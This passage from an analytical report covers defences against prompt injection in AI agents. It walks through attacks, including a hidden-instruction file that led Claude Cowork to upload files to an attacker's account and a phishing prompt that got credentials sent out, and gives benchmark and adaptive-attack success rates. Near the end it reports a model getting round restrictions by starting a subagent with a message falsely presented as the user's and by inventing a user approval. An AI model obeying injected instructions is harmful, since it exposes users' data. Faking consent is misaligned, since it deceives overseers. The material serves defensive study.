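The new rules raised so many false alarms on OpenClaw's current code that people had to sort through the results by hand. The percentages therefore show that flaws in this kind of software follow recognisable patterns, but they don't measure how many flaws remain.

In the other study, Niu and colleagues tested OpenClaw and two related platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw. They planted marked credentials in each agent's workspace and looked for them in nine places, including replies, outgoing messages, memory files and logs. They note that skills and plugins receive the agent's full privileges when they load, and that calls to outside services use one shared set of credentials. So a skill that only needs to check the weather could use the same credentials as one that sends email.

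Niu and colleagues note that OpenClaw can restrict each subagent's tools and set rules for particular file paths. These limits apply to what a model may request, but the code that enforces them still runs with full privileges, as does any plugin loaded into the same process.

Taking away the reader agent's tools prevents its model from requesting a shell command, but a flaw in the code that processes the email could let an attacker run one without any request from the model. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, in which the software runs a skill's setup code before the permission check. OpenSSH avoided this weakness by putting the code that handles strangers' data in a process without special privileges. An equivalent design for OpenClaw would run the reader and the software that handles its input under a separate restricted account or on a virtual machine.

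### Containment instead of separation

Vendors have put more work into limiting what a whole agent can access. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that coding agents run command-line tools with the user's own permissions. It recommends that the operating system block unapproved network connections and any changes to files outside the project. Checks inside the agent's software aren't enough, because an approved command can start another program that those checks can't monitor.

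Some products separate powers in how they handle credentials. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared, and the user's credentials stay outside that machine. SC Media recommends a stronger version in which a separate process holds the credential and makes the network request, so the agent can choose only an operation and its inputs. SC Media found no single project that offered this in full.

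Containment still leaves one agent reading untrusted text and acting on it. Anthropic describes an attack on Cowork that exploited this:

1. A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account.
2. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file service.
3. The network filter saw that the destination was Anthropic's own address, which Cowork needs in order to work, and let the upload through.
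4. The files arrived in the attacker's account.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by having a proxy reject any request that doesn't carry that virtual machine's own access token. Separating the agents might have stopped the attack earlier, because a reading agent with access only to the malicious file would have had nothing else to upload.

Separation wouldn't have helped in another of Anthropic's cases. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a privileged agent would have received it as a trusted request. Blocking the outgoing connection or access to the credentials file would have stopped the theft.

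### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's initial report. In June, an engineer on the wallet team installed software that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the device, but the incident exposed information about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, the attackers infected another employee's computer through a fake recruitment process. On October 20, they used that computer and the AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. One of these devices had permission to deploy software on Binance's systems, and the attackers used that permission nine days later to start the theft.

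NDTV Profit's *Binance Hack* differs slightly, reporting that the attackers used the tool to reach the credential for deploying software. Neither account mentions hidden instructions or describes what the tool could read, which actions it could take or whose permissions it used, so it is unclear whether separating agents would have helped. If the attackers gave the tool commands directly from the employee's computer, the case resembles Anthropic's phishing test, and narrower permissions would have been the more useful defence.

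### An access-approval system

ConductorOne, whose software manages access to companies' systems, has built a product much closer to Willison's pattern. The product's agents handle employees' requests for access, where one wrong approval could expose a whole company's systems. *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* is ConductorOne's own account of the product and reports no measurements.

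The system labels its own code and administrator-approved settings as high trust. Everything else is low trust, including the reason an employee gives for a request, account names, and data from other companies. Quarantined agents process the low-trust material. Each has a narrow job, such as summarising a reason or extracting fields from a message, and none has a tool for approving access. Privileged agents can approve, deny or reassign a request, but they never receive the original low-trust text.

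Suppose an employee writes that they are on call, need the production database and must have approval immediately:

1. A quarantined agent reads the text and returns a fixed choice, such as "urgent operational need".
2. A privileged agent receives that choice with the company's policy and the details of the request.
3. It approves the request, denies it or passes it to someone else, using only the tools on its list.
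4. The system records the decision under the agent's own identity. Administrators can review or revoke that agent's permissions as they would an employee's.

ConductorOne says that even a fully compromised quarantined agent "has nowhere to go". The agent can't act directly, but its answer can still influence the privileged agent's decision. Even without an injection, an employee who falsely claims to be on call may get the same category as one who really is. The privileged agent would need to check the claim against a source that the employee can't edit, such as the on-call schedule.

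ConductorOne says the quarantined agents mostly answer with fixed choices but sometimes return cleaned summaries. When they return summaries, the protection is closer to that of OpenClaw's reader. The quarantined agent is supposed to remove anything that looks like a command, but an injection could make it keep one.

Customers can add their own instructions, such as a ban on giving contractors access to production systems. ConductorOne says these can only tighten the agent's behaviour. But it describes them as additions to the agent's prompt, which a model may misapply. A check in ordinary code that rejects any approval for a contractor would enforce the ban even when the model made a mistake.

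## Whether injection-resistant models make separation unnecessary

The main argument against separating the agents is that prompt injection may be going away. If a model reliably ignores instructions hidden in an email, keeping the email from it makes it complete fewer tasks without preventing any attacks. In the MultiAgentDojo tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defense, so separation reduced the number of tasks completed and added no protection.

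Anthropic's recent models have made the argument that separation is unnecessary more plausible. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. It also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

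The argument can be put as a comparison of costs. Suppose separation stops every injection but costs an amount c per task in lost usefulness. It is worth having if

q × p × H > c,

where q is the share of tasks in which the agent meets an injection, p is the chance that the injection succeeds, and H is the average harm when it does. To take invented numbers, suppose separation makes an agent fail one more task in five, each worth $5, so c is $1. Suppose also that one task in 1,000 contains an injection. If p is 0.1%, separation pays only if a successful attack does more than $1 million of harm. If p is 50%, $2,000 of harm is enough. Published estimates of p for a single model, Opus 5, run from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the attacker.

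### Training and detection

Developers build resistance into a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. In a typical example, a user asks for a summary of a document that contains a planted command. Training makes the model more likely to summarise the document and less likely to obey the command. With enough varied examples, the model should also ignore commands it has never seen.

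Other defences change what the model reads. As Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, "sandwich prompting" repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, and "spotlighting" marks or encodes that text to make its origin more obvious to the model. DataFilter uses a separate model to delete planted instructions and keep the material the task needs. Developers can add these defences to an existing agent fairly easily, but they generally rely on what a model has learned, so they offer no hard guarantee.

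Detectors look for attacks without rewriting the text. Many of Anthropic's products use detectors called prompt injection probes, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Claude Code's auto mode combines these probes with the check on proposed actions described earlier, so an attack has to get past both.

### Rates in the developers' system cards

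A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, since succeeded by Fable 5.2, Anthropic gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which worked with British and American government AI institutes and with model developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Contestants in public competitions wrote the attacks, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on many models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the contestants had not targeted, so these attacks were not adapted to the models in the table. The figures give the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the stated number of attempts:

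| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another developer | | | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | | | 24–53% |

The Claude models ran without injection probes, while the other developers' models may have had extra safeguards, so the comparison probably doesn't favor Claude in that respect. Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% when it used a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with ordinary tools.

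These rates depend on the choice of attacks as well as on the model. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes results from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Anthropic's report had by then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and had started counting answers from the older models that take over when a safety classifier blocks a request.

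Later Claude models seem to have kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. The small Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), but it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. That gap matters for products that have a small model read outside content and return its answer as free text, as Claude Code does with web pages.

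Other developers' system cards are hard to compare with Anthropic's. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published as of June 2026 and found that they used different tests and different kinds of document. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports few failures when an attacker types an injection directly into the chat. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which are the attacks that separation is meant to stop.

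### The same model against a better attacker

An adaptive attacker revises its injections in response to what the model does. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker of this kind, which improves through search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human experts. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded against models that reason before answering:

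| Model | Older Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes | Scenarios broken despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5's resistance fell from about 97% of attempts to 9% in the same scenarios because the attacker had improved. The probes cut the attack success rate by 80% for Opus 5 but by only 19% for Sonnet 5. Most of the attacks that beat Sonnet 5 apparently beat the probes too, so multiplying the failure rates of the model and the probes would greatly overstate the protection.

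A fixed benchmark can miss this because it measures an average over a limited set of attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works. If s(x) is the chance that text x takes over the agent, B is the benchmark's set of attacks and X is the set of all possible texts, the benchmark reports

the average of s(x) over B,

and the attacker looks for

the maximum of s(x) over X.

The average can be zero while the maximum is close to 1. Training on attacks like those in B lowers the average but, as Ye and colleagues suspected, may do little about an unfamiliar x. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related warning about the company's alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

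Two earlier studies found the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) describes adaptive attacks that broke 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a large public competition in which contestants succeeded at least sometimes against every frontier model tested. Both predate Fable 5.1, so they are evidence of how defences tend to fail rather than how resistant the newest models are.

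Anthropic regards the stronger Shade test as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do so well, because they usually don't know exactly how the target is set up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are fair reasons not to read 90.93% as a forecast. But an attacker can often buy or download the same product, practise in private and send only the finished injection, so the victim may see only one attempt. That practice would help less against an agent with unusual tools or instructions.

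Fable 5.1's result in the table includes answers from the older Opus 4.8, which responds when Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier blocks a request. That happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

This is the best evidence for the view that training can solve the problem, but it doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which here is 3/2,826, or 0.11%. The attempts also weren't a random sample, because the classifier had removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks. That classifier, a safeguard against one kind of misuse, had sent most of this work to a model that was easier to hijack, and users get only the protection of the model that answers them.

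Results for agents that use a screen are more encouraging but less certain. The older Shade succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) against Fable 5.1, although screen use was the model's weakest area on the fixed benchmark. Anthropic reports results for the stronger Shade only in coding, so the low rate on screens may be partly due to a weaker attacker. In a separate browser test, attacks that worked on Opus 4.7 succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none of 1,100 with auto mode. Nobody had adapted those attacks to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode.

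### A thousand attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each injection attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can make a thousand attempts with little effort. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions sent to a thousand inboxes, where an agent may summarise each copy.

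These attempts wouldn't be independent, since the email is the same and many of the agents may run the same model. In the extreme case, the email has a 0.1% chance of working on every agent and otherwise works on none. The chance of any success then falls from 63% to 0.1%, but a success compromises all thousand inboxes, so the expected number of victims is still one.

Repeated attempts on one task aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 0.1%, but a thousand attempts on one randomly chosen task have only about a 1% chance of succeeding even once, since 99% of tasks are immune.

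In older test results, repeated attempts raised the success rate, but by less than if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached 98% by the 20th.

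An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. If the chance of success per attempt rises from 0.1% to 1% after 100 failures, the chance of at least one success within 400 attempts is about 96%, compared with 33% without learning. A published success rate for 15 attempts therefore can't establish whether an attacker would succeed or fail over 1,000.

Peters-Gill and colleagues cite earlier work that documented injections on public web pages and in other real-world sources, so q in the cost comparison isn't zero for an agent that browses. But a count of planted instructions doesn't show how many agents obeyed them, or how many of the instructions were written by someone capable of adapting an attack. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page also gets a new attempt with each agent that visits, without any further work. If the agents ignore the instruction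 without mentioning it, no one may notice the failed attempts.

### Whether better models make separation cheaper

Better models may also reduce c, the usefulness a developer gives up to keep the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect CaMeL to lose less usefulness as models get better at planning and writing programs, and in their tests the loss did tend to be smaller for more capable models.

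Better planning would recover only some of the lost tasks. In Nikolaou and colleagues' run of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a planner that corrected every failed plan would have raised utility only from 51% to 73%, because security policies blocked the remaining tasks. Going much higher would require looser policies, user approvals or plans that avoid the blocked calls. A better model would also improve an ordinary agent, so the utility gap between the two narrows only if the separated agent improves faster.

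Stronger models can also write better attacks. Shade is an automated system, and improvements to it undid most of the resistance Opus 5 had shown in coding. It would be risky to remove a structural limit in the expectation that p will keep falling.

### Combining resistance with separation

*Twin Agent* treats the two approaches as complementary. Training and detectors increase the amount of text an attacker needs to take over a model, and separation reduces the amount that can reach it. If N is the information the task needs, b is the limit on what the reading agent may pass on, and A is the length of the shortest injection that works, then a useful and secure design needs

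N ≤ b < A.

The researchers observe that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long injections, so their design can rely on a resistant model and allow hints in plain language. If the shortest successful injection (A) is longer, the limit on hints (b) can be higher, and the agent loses less useful information. But nobody can measure A exactly, and an attacker who finds a shorter injection may make a previously safe limit unsafe.

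Resistance also helps with a weakness that the basic split does not fix. In the case of Bob's document, a resistant reader would return the right address more often, though not if the attacker had simply replaced the address in the notes.

Limits on authority are useful even without an attacker, because a model that resists injections may still exceed what its user allowed. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model got around restrictions to finish a task in less than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a subagent refused to post a code review because a message from another agent didn't count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with a message that it presented as written by the user. Auto mode blocked the command. In another case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation that the user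 had never written.

In these cases the false approval came from the agent itself, so neither resistance to outside text nor separation from it would have prevented them. Preventing them depends on enforcing the rule, mentioned earlier for Claude Code, that an agent's message can't count as the user's approval.
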